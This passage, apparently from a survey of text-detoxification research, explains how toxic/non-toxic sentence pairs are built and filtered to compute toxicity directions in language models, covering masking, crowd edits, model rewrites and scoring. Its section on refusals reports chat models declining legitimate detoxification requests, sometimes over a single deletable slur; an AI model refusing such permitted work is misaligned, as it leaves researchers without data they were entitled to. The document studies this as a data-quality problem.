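These pairs are well checked, but they were built for hate, which the researchers define as abuse aimed at group characteristics such as religion or ethnic origin. One common way to flip the label was to change the target, for example from "black people" to "the local council". The edited post is no longer hateful under this definition, yet it can be just as insulting. Both texts would then be toxic in the broader sense used for detoxification, and the difference between them would mostly reflect who is being insulted.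 Other edits suit detoxification better, such as "Muslims are not a threat to the UK", which negates an attack while keeping its subject. Anyone who wants a toxicity direction from this dataset would have to rescore both texts in each pair and drop the pairs that only swap the target.

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, found signs of this problem in classifiers. They compared BERT classifiers trained only on original posts with others trained partly on counterfactual edits, and tested them on posts that mention gender or an identity group. With the edits, the share of harmless posts flagged rose from 36% to 43% for hate and from 16% to 37% for sexism. The classifiers trained with edits also missed far fewer abusive posts, so part of the rise may come from flagging more posts of every kind. On HateCheck, a suite of purpose-written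 test posts, false alarms for hate fell from 24% to 8%. But among the types of edit, those that altered identity or gender words led to the most false alarms on that suite. A direction averaged over such edits could likewise come to represent the mention of a group.

Accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% for the classifier used in the first round to 95% for the one used in the fourth. But the later classifiers were trained on thousands of new original posts as well as the edits, and Vidgen and colleagues did not measure how much the edits alone contributed.

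### People and models as editors

In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models could replace the human editors. They took existing human edits of sexist and hateful posts, including those by Vidgen and colleagues, and had three systems edit the same original posts. Polyjuice, built on GPT-2, makes general-purpose changes such as adding a negation or swapping a word. Flan-T5 and ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5 Turbo) received instructions close to those given to people: remove as much hate speech as possible with as few changes as possible.

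| Editor | Mean words changed, sexism / hate | Mean similarity to the original, sexism / hate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.4 / 6.7 | 0.81 / 0.73 |
| Polyjuice | 1.7 / 1.7 | 0.90 / 0.89 |
| Flan-T5 | 2.6 / 2.6 | 0.91 / 0.86 |
| ChatGPT | 11.6 / 14.5 | 0.67 / 0.67 |

The similarity is the cosine between sentence embeddings, vectors that represent whole sentences. Polyjuice and Flan-T5 scored highest on this measure, but many of their edits did not remove the sexism or hate. Polyjuice changed "I do not like female engineering teachers" to "I do not like female managers teachers". Flan-T5 reworded "Men are more willing to take risks than women" using "less" but kept the stereotype. ChatGPT usually removed the sexism or hate but changed the text much more, replacing the sentence about teachers with "I do not have a preference for female or male engineering teachers."

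To measure how often edits failed to flip the label, two of the researchers labelled 100 edits per system for each kind of abuse, without seeing the originals. ChatGPT's edits failed in 14% of cases for sexism and 42% for hate. Across all three systems the failure rates were 57% and 70%, so Polyjuice and Flan-T5 averaged about 79% and 84%. Some of ChatGPT's failures were refusals. The researchers had searched for one stock phrase to filter out refusals, but those worded differently stayed in the data as supposedly hateful posts. If such a refusal became half of a matched pair, the difference vector would mainly reflect the contrast between a social media post and a polite apology.

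Classifiers trained with human edits generalised best to new hate speech datasets, and those trained with ChatGPT's edits did nearly as well. For sexism, a mixture of human and automatic edits worked best. Sen and colleagues concluded that people still had to check the labels.

Newer models show a similar trade-off on a related task. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked language models to edit a text so that their own prediction about it would change. The models usually succeeded but changed far more of the text than necessary. When asked for the smallest possible edit, they typically changed too little to alter the prediction.

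One remedy is to give the model feedback after each attempt and let it try again, as *iFlip* (2026) does. People judged the resulting edits more complete than those of earlier methods. Feedback that pointed to the most important words led to fewer flipped labels than other kinds of feedback. That test was about whether one sentence follows from another, which seldom depends on a single word, so the result may not apply to insults.

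Checking whether an edit flipped the label can be difficult. In an example from *Truth or Twist?* (2025), Llama 3 70B edited a sports report to make it a business report by inserting terms such as "stock market", but the text was still about a baseball game. Human and model judges can disagree about the label of such a text. Besides the flip and the size of the edit, a third test is whether the edit changes the right words. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) proposes measuring this by how much the edit overlaps with the passages that human annotators marked as the reason for the label. For toxicity pairs, this check would catch edits that change the target of an insult but leave the insult in place.

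### Masking word by word

In *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace*, Wang, Sudhakar and Ji (2021) wanted pairs for finding a direction. Earlier work on gender bias had built such pairs by swapping "he" and "she". Wang et al. saw three obstacles to doing the same for toxicity: there are many offensive words, whether a word offends often depends on context, and offensive words have no inoffensive counterpart. They therefore replaced each toxic word with BERT's mask token, the placeholder for a missing word that BERT learns to predict during training.

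A toxicity classifier decides which words to mask. Starting from a sentence of n words, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Make one copy of the sentence for each word, with only that word masked.
2. Score every copy with the classifier and keep the copy with the lowest probability of being toxic.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between this copy and the original sentence. If the similarity begins to decay, discard the sentence.
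4. If the probability is below 0.25, stop and pair the copy with the original. Otherwise return to step 1 with the masked copy and try each remaining word.

Step 3 exists because a sentence with too many masks no longer resembles the original. Wang and colleagues do not say how large a drop counts as decay.

Suppose the classifier gives the sentence "that silly idea came from a complete fool" a toxicity probability of 0.93. All scores in this example are invented.

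| Word masked | Invented score, first round | Invented score, second round |
|---|---|---|
| that | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| silly | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| idea | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| came | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| from | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| a | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| complete | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| fool | 0.41 | already masked |

In the first round, masking "fool" lowers the score most, to 0.41. That is still above the 0.25 threshold, so the algorithm tries the other seven words with "fool" masked. Masking "silly" as well lowers the score to 0.12, and the search stops. The non-toxic half of the pair is "that ____ idea came from a complete ____", with blanks for the masked words. If its similarity to the original were, say, 0.94, the pair would probably be kept.

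The search took 15 scores, while testing every combination of masks in an eight-word sentence would take 255. The search is greedy, meaning that it chooses the best single mask at each step and never reconsiders it. It also depends entirely on the classifier. In one of the published pairs, the algorithm masked the first "pathetic" in "simply pathetic really pathetic" and left the second. In another, it masked the harmless word "oh" along with the insult.

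Wang and colleagues worried that an ordinary classifier would mask the names of identity groups, since such names often appear in abusive training texts, so they used one trained on Wikipedia comments in which toxic and non-toxic mentions of these groups were balanced. Their worry was reasonable, since *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) reports that language models that mark the toxic words in a text tend to include the target of the abuse by mistake. Simple lists of toxic words did better than these models on text from unfamiliar sources, which suggests that a word list might also work for masking, although it cannot account for context.

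### From masked pairs to a subspace

The researchers applied the algorithm to toxic texts from Wikipedia talk pages, reader comments from the Civil Comments platform, and RealToxicityPrompts. The mean similarity between a toxic sentence and its masked version was 0.937 for Wikipedia, 0.948 for Civil Comments and 0.968 for RealToxicityPrompts, with standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.07. These averages include the pairs that the similarity check later removed.

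Wang and colleagues then computed BERT's embedding of each sentence and subtracted the masked version's embedding from the toxic version's. They ran principal component analysis on each difference vector d and its negative, −d. Including the negatives made the mean exactly zero, so the analysis gives the same directions as the singular-vector estimator. It had 10,682 inputs for Civil Comments, 6,462 for Wikipedia and 4,992 for RealToxicityPrompts. If these figures count difference vectors, there were half as many pairs, because each pair contributes two vectors.

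A large component may be unsafe to delete. Suppose toxic sentences lie at 5 along one component and their masked versions at 0. Projection sets both to 0, which moves the toxic sentences to where the masked ones were. Along another component, the toxic sentences might lie at 0 and the masked ones at 5. The analysis ranks the two components equally because the differences are the same size, but deleting the second would move the masked sentences to where the toxic ones were.

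The researchers therefore preferred components of the first kind. They selected seven of the 32 components and found that adding more brought little benefit. Their selection rule was enough for Wikipedia, but for the other two corpora it worked only for the first two or three components, and they chose the rest by trial and error on validation data.

To test the subspaces, the researchers trained a linear classifier on BERT embeddings for each corpus. They counted how many of 1,000 toxic and 1,000 non-toxic sentences each classifier flagged, then removed a subspace derived from a different corpus and counted again.

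| Source of the subspace | Test corpus | Toxic sentences flagged, before and after | Non-toxic sentences flagged, before and after | Mean cosine between embeddings before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | RealToxicityPrompts | 890, about 29 | 216, 3 | 0.81 |
| Civil Comments | Wikipedia | 867, 1 | 134, 0 | 0.80 |
| Wikipedia | Civil Comments | 834, 3 | 300, 0 | 0.73 |
| Wikipedia | RealToxicityPrompts | 890, 37 | 216, 4 | 0.77 |
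| RealToxicityPrompts | Civil Comments | 834, 42 | 300, 13 | 0.68 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | Wikipedia | 867, 170 | 134, 23 | 0.71 |

The figure of about 29 is derived from the reported accuracy of 51.3%. In every combination, at least 80% of the correct toxic predictions disappeared. The researchers take this as evidence that one low-dimensional toxic subspace underlies all three corpora.

### What a fixed classifier can show

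The transfer between corpora is evidence that the pairs captured something general, since a direction that captured only one corpus's quirks would have had little effect on the others. It is weaker evidence that the embeddings no longer encode toxicity. The classifiers were trained on unmodified embeddings and were not retrained on the modified ones. They then labeled nearly every sentence non-toxic, which gives about 50% accuracy on a balanced test. Adding a suitable constant vector to every embedding could produce the same result without erasing any information.

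Wang and colleagues did not train new classifiers on the modified embeddings, and a new classifier might still detect the toxicity. Suppose toxic sentences lie at (2, 1) and non-toxic ones at (0, 0), and the fixed classifier flags anything whose first coordinate exceeds 1. Setting the first coordinate to zero moves the toxic sentences to (0, 1), so the fixed classifier misses them all. A new classifier that flags a second coordinate above 0.5 would still separate the two groups.

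Their analysis of single components shows how easily the number of toxic predictions can change. With nothing removed, the Wikipedia classifier flagged 1,001 of the 2,000 validation sentences. Removing only the first component lowered the number to 217. Removing only the fifth raised it to 1,978, apparently on the same 2,000 sentences, even though the embeddings hardly changed (their cosine similarity to the originals was 0.983). Removing the fifth component more likely pushed the embeddings across the classifier's boundary than made almost every harmless comment toxic.

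The projection also removed more than the masked words had contributed. The researchers measured the gap between the part of each toxic embedding that they deleted and the actual difference vector, relative to the size of the difference vectors. The seven-component subspaces gave errors of 1.49 for Civil Comments, 1.71 for Wikipedia and 2.35 for RealToxicityPrompts, all worse than the error of 1 that deleting nothing would give. The deleted part presumably included much of what the sentences had in common.

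Wang and colleagues deliberately left generated text out of these tests because they could not have told whether an improvement came from the subspace or from the step that turns embeddings back into words. Later work on text-generating models found smaller effects. When Uppaal and colleagues projected a toxic subspace out of GPT-2 medium's weights, more than half of the measured toxicity remained. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) reports an experiment that removed individual vectors rather than a whole subspace. Switching off the 500 most toxic vectors lowered the toxicity score by only 0.08 for GPT-2 and 0.04 for Qwen3, a more recent model. The paper attributes this to the remaining vectors, which can combine to produce toxic content again.

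### What small edits leave out

Masking controls topic, word order and sentence length better than any other way of making pairs. For example, "That ____ idea came from a complete ____" replaces each toxic word with one blank and leaves the other words in place. This close matching reduces the noise in the direction.

The mask itself is the most obvious drawback. It appears mainly in the non-toxic halves, so every difference vector contains the contrast between a word and a placeholder. Averaging does not remove this contrast, which may also contribute to the large first component that Wang and colleagues found. Masking random harmless words in a second set of sentences would show how large this effect is, but they did not run that control. Some of their toxic halves also contained masks, in place of words outside the classifier's vocabulary, but these offset the contrast only slightly. Models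 that write text from left to right, such as GPT-2, have no mask token. To use the method with them, researchers would have to delete the words, so the two halves would no longer be the same length, or fill the gaps, so the procedure would no longer be automatic.

Masking also deletes content. In one published pair, the algorithm masked "liar" in a remark about a politician, which removed the accusation of dishonesty. The cosine similarity can remain high because every other word is the same. Wang and colleagues conclude from their averages that masking generally does not alter meaning significantly, but they do not report how similar unrelated sentences are under the same measure, so an average of 0.95 is hard to interpret.

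A human editor who writes "is wrong" instead of masking "liar" keeps part of the accusation but changes more of the sentence. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argue in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that larger edits can be worthwhile because minimal ones produce simplistic changes. They generated looser counterfactuals of film reviews that read more naturally, and in some settings sentiment classifiers trained on these did better than classifiers trained on human minimal edits. Variety in training data can help a classifier, but a detoxification direction also absorbs any change in style that the looser edits share.

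Some toxic texts contain no word that an editor or a program could single out. The organisers' *Task description* for a 2021 competition on finding the toxic words in online comments requires these words only "when detecting such spans is possible". According to *WLV-RIT at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021), 485 of the 7,939 toxic posts in the training data, or 6%, had no marked words. One of these posts is "So is his mother. They are silver spoon parasites." A classifier might still pick out "parasites", but the contempt also lies in the charge of inherited privilege and in extending it to the man's mother. The masking algorithm would either mask words until little of the remark was left and then probably discard it, or stop once the score fell below 0.25 and record the rest as non-toxic.

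## Rewrites written by language models

Researchers have started to use language models instead of crowd workers to rewrite sentences. A model can rephrase a whole sentence from a short instruction, whereas masking can only blank out words and budgets limit how many sentences crowd workers can rewrite. Because the same instruction applies to every sentence, any requirement in it besides non-toxicity affects every pair.

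### How DESTEIN builds its pairs

For the steering method DESTEIN, Li and colleagues wanted toxic texts typical of the model they meant to detoxify. They used the 500 most toxic of 10,000 texts that GPT-2 large had generated without a prompt, each up to 100 tokens long. Pairs made this way are self-induced, meaning that the toxic half comes from the model being detoxified.

GPT-4 wrote the non-toxic half of each pair. The researchers instructed it to rephrase each toxic text "in a non-toxic, respectful, and positive manner" without changing its meaning. They then kept only pairs whose two texts had similar likelihoods, because a large gap could mean that the texts differed in fluency or coherence rather than toxicity.

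The last step added one kind of cue prompt to the toxic texts and another to the non-toxic ones. Li and colleagues chose generic cues like those in Self-Detoxify, an earlier method that uses a negative prefix to make a model more toxic and then steers it the opposite way. They drew 20 of the finished pairs at random to compute the direction for GPT-2 large, and 40 for larger models.

The larger models, such as LLaMA2 and OPT, produce toxic text so rarely that 10,000 unprompted samples did not contain enough of it. The researchers therefore prompted these models with 1,000 toxic sentences from ParaDetox. They describe this as a way to save computation, since they mainly wanted to show that the method scales. It makes the pairs less purely self-induced, because the topics and tone of the toxic halves depend partly on internet posts that somebody else selected.

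### What the instruction and the cues add

In an invented example, the complaint "The stupid bus is late again and I'm soaked" becomes "The bus is late again and I'm soaked" when a rewrite removes only the rudeness. A positive rewrite might be "I hope the bus comes soon so I can get dry," which is also non-toxic but turns the complaint into a hope.

GPT-4 received the same instruction for every text, so any shift toward cheerfulness is consistent across the pairs and remains after averaging. A model steered along the resulting direction might avoid criticism and bad news as well as insults. Li and colleagues tested toxicity, fluency, diversity and performance on a broad knowledge benchmark, but none of these tests would reveal such a change. Asking GPT-4 for a neutral tone would avoid the most obvious part of the problem.

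The two halves of each pair also come from different models. GPT-2 large easily becomes incoherent when it generates text without a prompt, whereas GPT-4 tends to polish the text it rephrases. The likelihood filter reduces this difference, but two texts can be equally likely and still differ in style.

The cues add a further difference. The activations of a text depend on any cue that comes before it. Let x be a toxic text, y its rewrite, T the toxic cue and N the non-toxic cue. The difference vector is

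h(N, y) − h(T, x) = [h(N, y) − h(N, x)] + [h(N, x) − h(T, x)].

The first bracket is the effect of changing the text with the cue held fixed, and the second is the effect of changing the cue with the text held fixed. The second effect would remain even if GPT-4 had returned every text unchanged. Li and colleagues report that the cues made the detoxification vectors more effective, but they do not measure the two effects separately.

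The second bracket is not necessarily a flaw, because a cue that mentions toxicity may activate the model's own representation of toxicity. Self-Detoxify relies on this kind of contrast. But reading an instruction to be rude may affect a model differently from reading a rude sentence, and a direction that mixes the two effects is harder to interpret.

These side effects can also distort the classifiers that set DESTEIN's steering strength at each attention head, because Li and colleagues trained them on the same pairs. A classifier could score well by detecting a cue or GPT-4's style, and the method would then steer strongly at a head that encodes little about toxicity. But the cues cannot be detectable at every head, since at least one head's classifier did barely better than guessing.

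### Larger sets of model rewrites

Other projects have produced model rewrites on a much larger scale, mainly to train rewriting systems. Moskovskiy, Pletenev and Panchenko (2024), in *LLMs to Replace Crowdsourcing For Parallel Data Creation?*, had Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters rewrite the toxic halves of 19,744 ParaDetox pairs. They instructed the models to preserve the meaning and add nothing to the text. The resulting dataset, PseudoParaDetox, has the same toxic halves as ParaDetox, so the models' rewrites can be compared directly with those of the crowd.

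*SynthDetoxM* (Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues, 2025) covers German, French, Spanish and Russian, with 4,000 pairs for each language. The researchers started from posts that human annotators had marked as toxic, split long ones into sentences and removed the sentences that Perspective did not rate as toxic. Nine open models rewrote the rest, using a prompt that required a "completely non-toxic and neutral" response and included a few examples from human-written pairs. For each text, the researchers kept the rewrites with the best combined score for non-toxicity and similarity to the original.

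Many of the toxic halves in SynthDetoxM are mild. According to Perspective, their average probability of being toxic ranged from 0.42 in French to 0.61 in German, compared with 0.08 to 0.15 for the rewrites. DESTEIN, by contrast, kept only the most toxic 5% of its samples. When the gap in toxicity is small, other differences between the halves make up a larger share of the direction.

*LLM in the Loop* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to hate speech, a harder case. It collected 11,905 hateful posts from four datasets and used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite them. The same model ran ParaDetox's meaning and toxicity checks in place of human annotators. The resulting dataset, ParaDeHate, has 8,276 pairs.

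In their evaluation, a toxicity classifier rated 31% of the original posts as non-toxic. Deleting listed toxic words raised this to 65%, and the model's rewrites raised it to 98%. This is the best argument for model rewrites, since the human-written corpora lost many posts whose hostility lay in the message rather than in particular words. However, the rewrites lost more of the original meaning than deletion did. On a scale where 1 means an identical text, their similarity to the original was 0.74, compared with 0.96 for deletion.

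*GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025), an entry in the rewriting competition, covers the most languages, using a dataset of toxic sentences in 15 languages. The team generated rewrites with its own best detoxification model and filtered them for meaning. It also discarded pairs that shared at least 90% of their five-character sequences, to make sure the model had changed something. This filter can also remove pairs that differ by only one word, because replacing a five-letter word in a 180-character sentence leaves the overlap just above 90%.

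### Refusals

Developers train most chat models to decline requests for abusive text. A request to detoxify a post also contains abusive text, and a model sometimes responds to the post instead of the request. Yuan and colleagues chose GPT-4o-mini over the larger GPT-4o partly because it refused less often in a small trial.

| Rewriter | Texts | Refusals at first | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no examples | 19,744 from ParaDetox | 94 | 0.48% |
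| Llama 3 8B, ten examples | 19,744 from ParaDetox | 22 | 0.11% |
| Llama 3 70B, no examples | 19,744 from ParaDetox | 27 | 0.14% |
| Llama 3 70B, ten examples | 19,744 from ParaDetox | 18 | 0.09% |
| GPT-4o | 20 from ParaDetox | 6 | 30% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 from ParaDetox | 4 | 20% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11,905 hateful posts | 4,103 | 34% |

The Llama figures are probably too low. For PseudoParaDetox, Moskovskiy and colleagues found some refusals by hand and wrote simple rules to detect similar ones, so they could have missed refusals that were worded differently. The samples of 20 are too small to give reliable rates. Yuan and colleagues eventually obtained 19,726 rewrites from ParaDetox, so GPT-4o-mini cannot have permanently refused many of those texts.

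ParaDetox is also an easy test because it contains only sentences that crowd workers had already managed to rewrite. The hateful posts were not filtered this way. Yuan and colleagues tried a more detailed prompt on the 4,103 refused posts, but it produced rewrites for only 474. The remaining 3,629, or 30% of the collection, were left unpaired.

Yuan and colleagues compare model refusals to crowd workers skipping sentences. However, a person skips a sentence when nothing would be left after removing the toxic content, while a model may refuse because of a single slur that it could have deleted. Refusals can therefore exclude posts that would have made good pairs.

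Refusals that stay in the data cause a different problem. Some openly decline the task, but others read like replies to the author of the post. One response in PseudoParaDetox was "I understand your frustration, but let's communicate respectfully." This sentence is fluent and polite, so it would pass a check for toxicity or grammar, and only a comparison with the original post would show that it isn't a rewrite.

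A few refusals can turn the direction because they resemble one another. In an invented example, suppose toxic texts and their rewrites lie 2 units apart along a toxicity axis, and a refusal also lies 20 units away along a perpendicular axis because it is so unlike a social media post. If 5% of the non-toxic halves are refusals, the mean difference is 2 along the toxicity axis and 0.05 × 20 = 1 along the refusal axis, which turns the direction by about 27 degrees.

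Refusals would distort the singular-vector estimator more because it squares the differences. The average squared difference is 4 along the toxicity axis and 0.05 × 400 = 20 along the refusal axis, so the top vector would point mostly toward refusals. In this example, the vector points more toward refusal than toxicity once refusals exceed 1% of the pairs. Steering along such a direction could make a model apologise or decline when it should answer politely.

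For SynthDetoxM, Moskovskiy and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise refusals in several languages, using artificial refusals written by other models. They also ranked candidate rewrites by non-toxicity multiplied by similarity to the toxic text. Refusals score low on similarity and copies of the toxic text score low on non-toxicity, so neither should rank near the top. Some researchers have instead altered models to make them comply with rewriting requests.

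### Over-softening

Even when a model complies with a request to detoxify a sentence, it can change too much of the meaning. In one Russian pair from SynthDetoxM, the speaker calls other people an obscene name, and the rewrite reads "I am a man, and you are wrong," although the original did not accuse anyone of being mistaken. A Spanish pair keeps more of the hostility by replacing an obscene curse with a wish for very bad luck.

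The models' tendency to give mild answers probably comes from the same training that causes refusals, although none of these studies tested this. Instructions such as "completely non-toxic" also encourage mild answers, because they rule out any remaining harshness without specifying how much of the meaning to keep.

The best evidence on how much meaning the rewrites preserve comes from the human evaluation of PseudoParaDetox. Moskovskiy, Pletenev and Panchenko trained a separate copy of BART on each set of pairs and had it rewrite toxic test sentences. Three annotators then judged the output.

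| Source of BART's training rewrites | Non-toxic | Same meaning | Fluency | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (ParaDetox) | 0.900 | 0.880 | 0.835 | 0.661 |
| Llama 3 8B, no examples | 0.970 | 0.600 | 0.750 | 0.437 |
| Llama 3 8B, ten examples | 0.930 | 0.810 | 0.835 | 0.629 |
| Llama 3 70B, no examples | 0.975 | 0.730 | 0.788 | 0.561 |
| Llama 3 70B, ten examples | 0.955 | 0.860 | 0.893 | 0.733 |

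BART lost the meaning in 40% of cases when trained on rewrites that the smaller Llama model produced without examples, compared with 12% when trained on the crowd's rewrites. Giving the smaller model ten examples reduced its figure to 19%, and giving the larger model ten examples brought its figure close to the crowd's. The researchers suggest that the examples led the models to change only the most toxic part of a sentence. The annotators judged BART's output, so these figures measure the quality of the pairs only indirectly.

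Adding more examples to the prompt also leaves more toxicity in the rewrites. In a further test, the researchers automatically graded rewrites by the altered Llama models. As the number of examples rose from 0 to 20, the 70B model's similarity score rose from 0.478 to 0.576, while its share of non-toxic output fell only from 99.5% to 97.0%. The 8B model's similarity score rose from 0.456 to 0.589, but its non-toxic share fell from 97.5% to 80.7%. A small model's rewrites therefore need much stricter checking when the prompt leads to light edits.

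These results suggest that the prompt in DESTEIN was poorly suited to isolating toxicity, because it contained no examples and specified a positive tone. However, GPT-4 may have kept more of the meaning than Llama 3 did under the same conditions.

### Starting from the neutral side

Researchers can also have a model make harmless sentences toxic. *K/DA* (Jeon, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) does this in Korean, where online slang changes quickly. For each neutral sentence, *K/DA* retrieves the nine most similar sentences from online communities, and a language model writes a toxic version that borrows their slang. A model then checks that both versions have the same content and that the toxic one is subtly offensive rather than openly abusive.

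This reversal lets researchers choose the type of toxicity in advance. Jeon and colleagues report that their data contain more implicit offensiveness than existing Korean datasets and that the two halves of each pair match closely. Masking and crowd rewriting tend to lose insults that contain no rude words, so pairs like these could fill that gap. The approach also adds a new side attribute, fashionable slang, which appears mainly in the toxic halves.

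Another team later checked the pairs while building a dataset of disguised toxic text, described in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025). Three native speakers reviewed all 7,555 pairs and found that a notable number of the "neutral" sentences were already toxic. Many neutral sentences also had several nearly identical toxic versions, from which the team picked one at random. The team kept 2,294 pairs (30%). Many of the discarded pairs were near-duplicates, so the 70% discarded is not an error rate.

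A pair in which both sentences are toxic adds little to the toxicity direction, but it still adds the model's other changes, such as changes to slang. Duplicates give some neutral sentences more weight than others, as multiple crowd rewrites do in ParaDetox.

In K/DA, the toxic texts carry traces of the model's writing, whereas in DESTEIN the non-toxic texts carry traces of GPT-4's. Combining equal numbers of pairs from both sets would cancel any trace they share, such as unusually tidy grammar, but not the slang in one set or the cheerfulness in the other.

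### Model rewrites and crowd rewrites compared

Models are cheap to run, whereas crowdsourcing projects pay for every rewrite. For PseudoParaDetox, Moskovskiy, Pletenev and Panchenko ran all their experiments on a single GPU, and the SynthDetoxM team chose models small enough to fit on one. Much of the remaining cost comes from checking the rewrites. In the Korean review, three people checked thousands of pairs, and Moskovskiy and colleagues concluded that model rewrites still need human inspection.

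Using a model to check its own rewrites saves money but may catch few bad ones. For ParaDeHate, GPT-4o-mini rewrote 7,802 posts at first, and another 474 were recovered later. The total, 8,276, is the size of the finished dataset, so if these counts are complete, no rewrites were rejected by the meaning and toxicity checks. Crowd workers were much stricter when they judged each other's rewrites.

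The evidence on the diversity of model-written rewrites is mixed. Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2023) repeated an earlier crowdsourcing study with ChatGPT and found its paraphrases more diverse than the crowd's. But these were paraphrases of ordinary requests to software, which contain no toxic language to soften. In detoxification, PseudoParaDetox reports that its models sometimes gave repetitive rewrites. The models were set to usually choose the most likely words, which would encourage repetition.

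For a detoxification direction, varied wording matters less than whether the rewrites share a change other than the removal of toxicity. A model could phrase every rewrite differently and still make all of them more formal. SynthDetoxM uses nine models, which reduces the influence of any one, but the nine may share tendencies because developers train chat models in similar ways.

Its results may reflect this uniformity. A rewriting system trained on 400 SynthDetoxM pairs per language beat one trained on 400 human-written pairs per language in 58% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that the human rewrites may be too complex or nuanced for a small model to learn. If so, model rewrites are easier to learn because they follow more regular patterns. This regularity helps a rewriting system, but any regular pattern unrelated to toxicity also remains after averaging and becomes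 part of the direction. The result may also reflect a bias in GPT-4o toward text that resembles its own.

Rewrites by language models are usually more grammatical than crowdsourced rewrites but less similar to the original. Yuan and colleagues trained one BART model on the crowdsourced ParaDetox rewrites and another on rewrites by GPT-4o-mini. A classifier rated 71% of the first model's sentences as fluent, compared with 91% of the second's. Similarity to the toxic original was 0.85 for the first model and 0.70 for the second.

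Good grammar becomes a side attribute when only one half of each pair has it. In the ParaDeHate evaluation, the classifier rated 47% of the original hateful posts and 76% of GPT-4o-mini's rewrites as fluent. A direction computed from these pairs would therefore point partly from careless writing toward correct writing.

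## Filtering pairs for toxicity, meaning and fluency

Every method of making pairs produces some bad ones. The rewrite may still be insulting, differ in meaning from the original, or be garbled. Crowdsourcing projects pay people to catch these faults. Most other projects score the pairs automatically and drop those whose scores fall outside chosen limits.

### The three checks

The toxicity filter should keep a pair only if a classifier scores the toxic text above an upper threshold and the rewrite below a lower one. A filter that checks only the rewrite will keep pairs in which neither text is toxic.

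The meaning check is usually the cosine similarity between embeddings of the two texts. For fluency, Logacheva and colleagues used a classifier trained on CoLA, English sentences labelled as grammatically acceptable or not. The 2024 TextDetox competition used ChrF, which measures how many character sequences a text shares with a human-written rewrite. In *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025*, Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues (2025) replaced ChrF with XCOMET-lite, a model built to grade machine translation.

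| Project | Toxicity | Meaning | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox, search of ParaNMT | Classifier, toxic above 0.8 | Cosine between 0.65 and 0.8 | No automatic check |
| TextDetox 2024, scoring of systems | Probability that the rewrite is non-toxic | Cosine with the toxic text | ChrF against a human rewrite |
| TextDetox 2025, scoring of systems | Probability compared with the toxic text and a human rewrite | Weighted cosine with both | XCOMET-lite |
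| DESTEIN | Perspective, top 500 of 10,000, toxic half only | None described | Similar likelihood |

The TextDetox scores have no pass mark because they are used to rank rewriting systems. The 2025 versions are also hard to use for filtering new pairs, because they compare each rewrite with a human-written one, and a new pair contains only the toxic text and the candidate rewrite.

A threshold chosen for one similarity model may not suit another. For one set of Hebrew sentences, the average similarity was 0.937 with a multilingual BERT, 0.888 with a Hebrew BERT and 0.685 with a method based on word counts.

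Some filters remove toxic sentences before anyone rewrites them. For the French data, Dementieva and colleagues kept sentences that Perspective scored at 50 or more out of 100, then used Llama 3.1 70B to judge whether each one could be detoxified. In the larger of the two French sources, this second step removed about half of the sentences that scored 75 or more, but only 22% of those between 50 and 75. The Italian team also removed tweets it considered too severe, and the Hebrew team kept only explicitly offensive comments. Filters like these make the toxic half of each pair more likely to be moderately and openly rude.

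### The joint score

Researchers often combine the three checks into one number, the joint score J. For n toxic texts x and their rewrites y,

J = (1/n) Σ STA(y) · SIM(x, y) · FL(y).

STA (style accuracy) measures whether the rewrite is non-toxic, SIM measures how similar it is to the original, and FL measures how fluent it is. Each score lies between 0 and 1. According to *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), researchers still sometimes rank models by the product of the three scores.

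Multiplying the three scores keeps the result low when one is bad, even if the other two are good. The table gives invented scores for three candidate rewrites of "That is a stupid idea".

| Candidate | STA | SIM | FL | Plain average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| That is a stupid idea | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| That is a bad idea | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| That is a good idea | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.75 |

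The first candidate is a copy, so its plain average is fairly high but its product is close to zero. The same happened with real data when Logacheva and colleagues scored unchanged toxic sentences as if they were rewrites. Similarity was 1.0, fluency 0.91 and style accuracy 0.02, which gives a plain average of 0.64 and a J of 0.02. The product does not help reject the third candidate, which praises the idea, because none of its three scores is low.

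The order of multiplying and averaging also matters. If one rewrite is polite but irrelevant (STA 1, SIM 0), another is a copy of the toxic original (STA 0, SIM 1), and both are fluent, then neither is usable. Multiplying the scores for each rewrite and then averaging the products gives 0, whereas averaging each score first and then multiplying the averages gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25.

A single cutoff on J can still accept a rewrite that partly fails on one score. A rewrite that scores 0.6 for non-toxicity and 1 for both meaning and fluency has a product of 0.60, almost the same as one that scores 0.85 on all three (0.61), yet the first may well still be toxic. Setting a separate minimum for each score is therefore safer for selecting pairs.

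The 2025 competition changed the toxicity score. A rewrite now gets 0 if the classifier rates it as more toxic than the original, and 1 if the classifier rates it as less toxic than the human rewrite. An exact copy is no more toxic than the original, so it does not get a 0 under this rule. Copies averaged a J of 0.475 over nine languages, compared with 0.536 for deleting listed words, 0.685 for the best team and 0.854 for human rewrites. A cutoff that worked with the 2022 score could let unchanged insults through with the 2025 score.

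### Filtering by likelihood

DESTEIN has no grammar check and relies on its likelihood filter, which drops a pair if a language model assigns very different probabilities to the two texts. Li and colleagues give no formula, but one natural version uses the average log-probability per token. For a text of T tokens,

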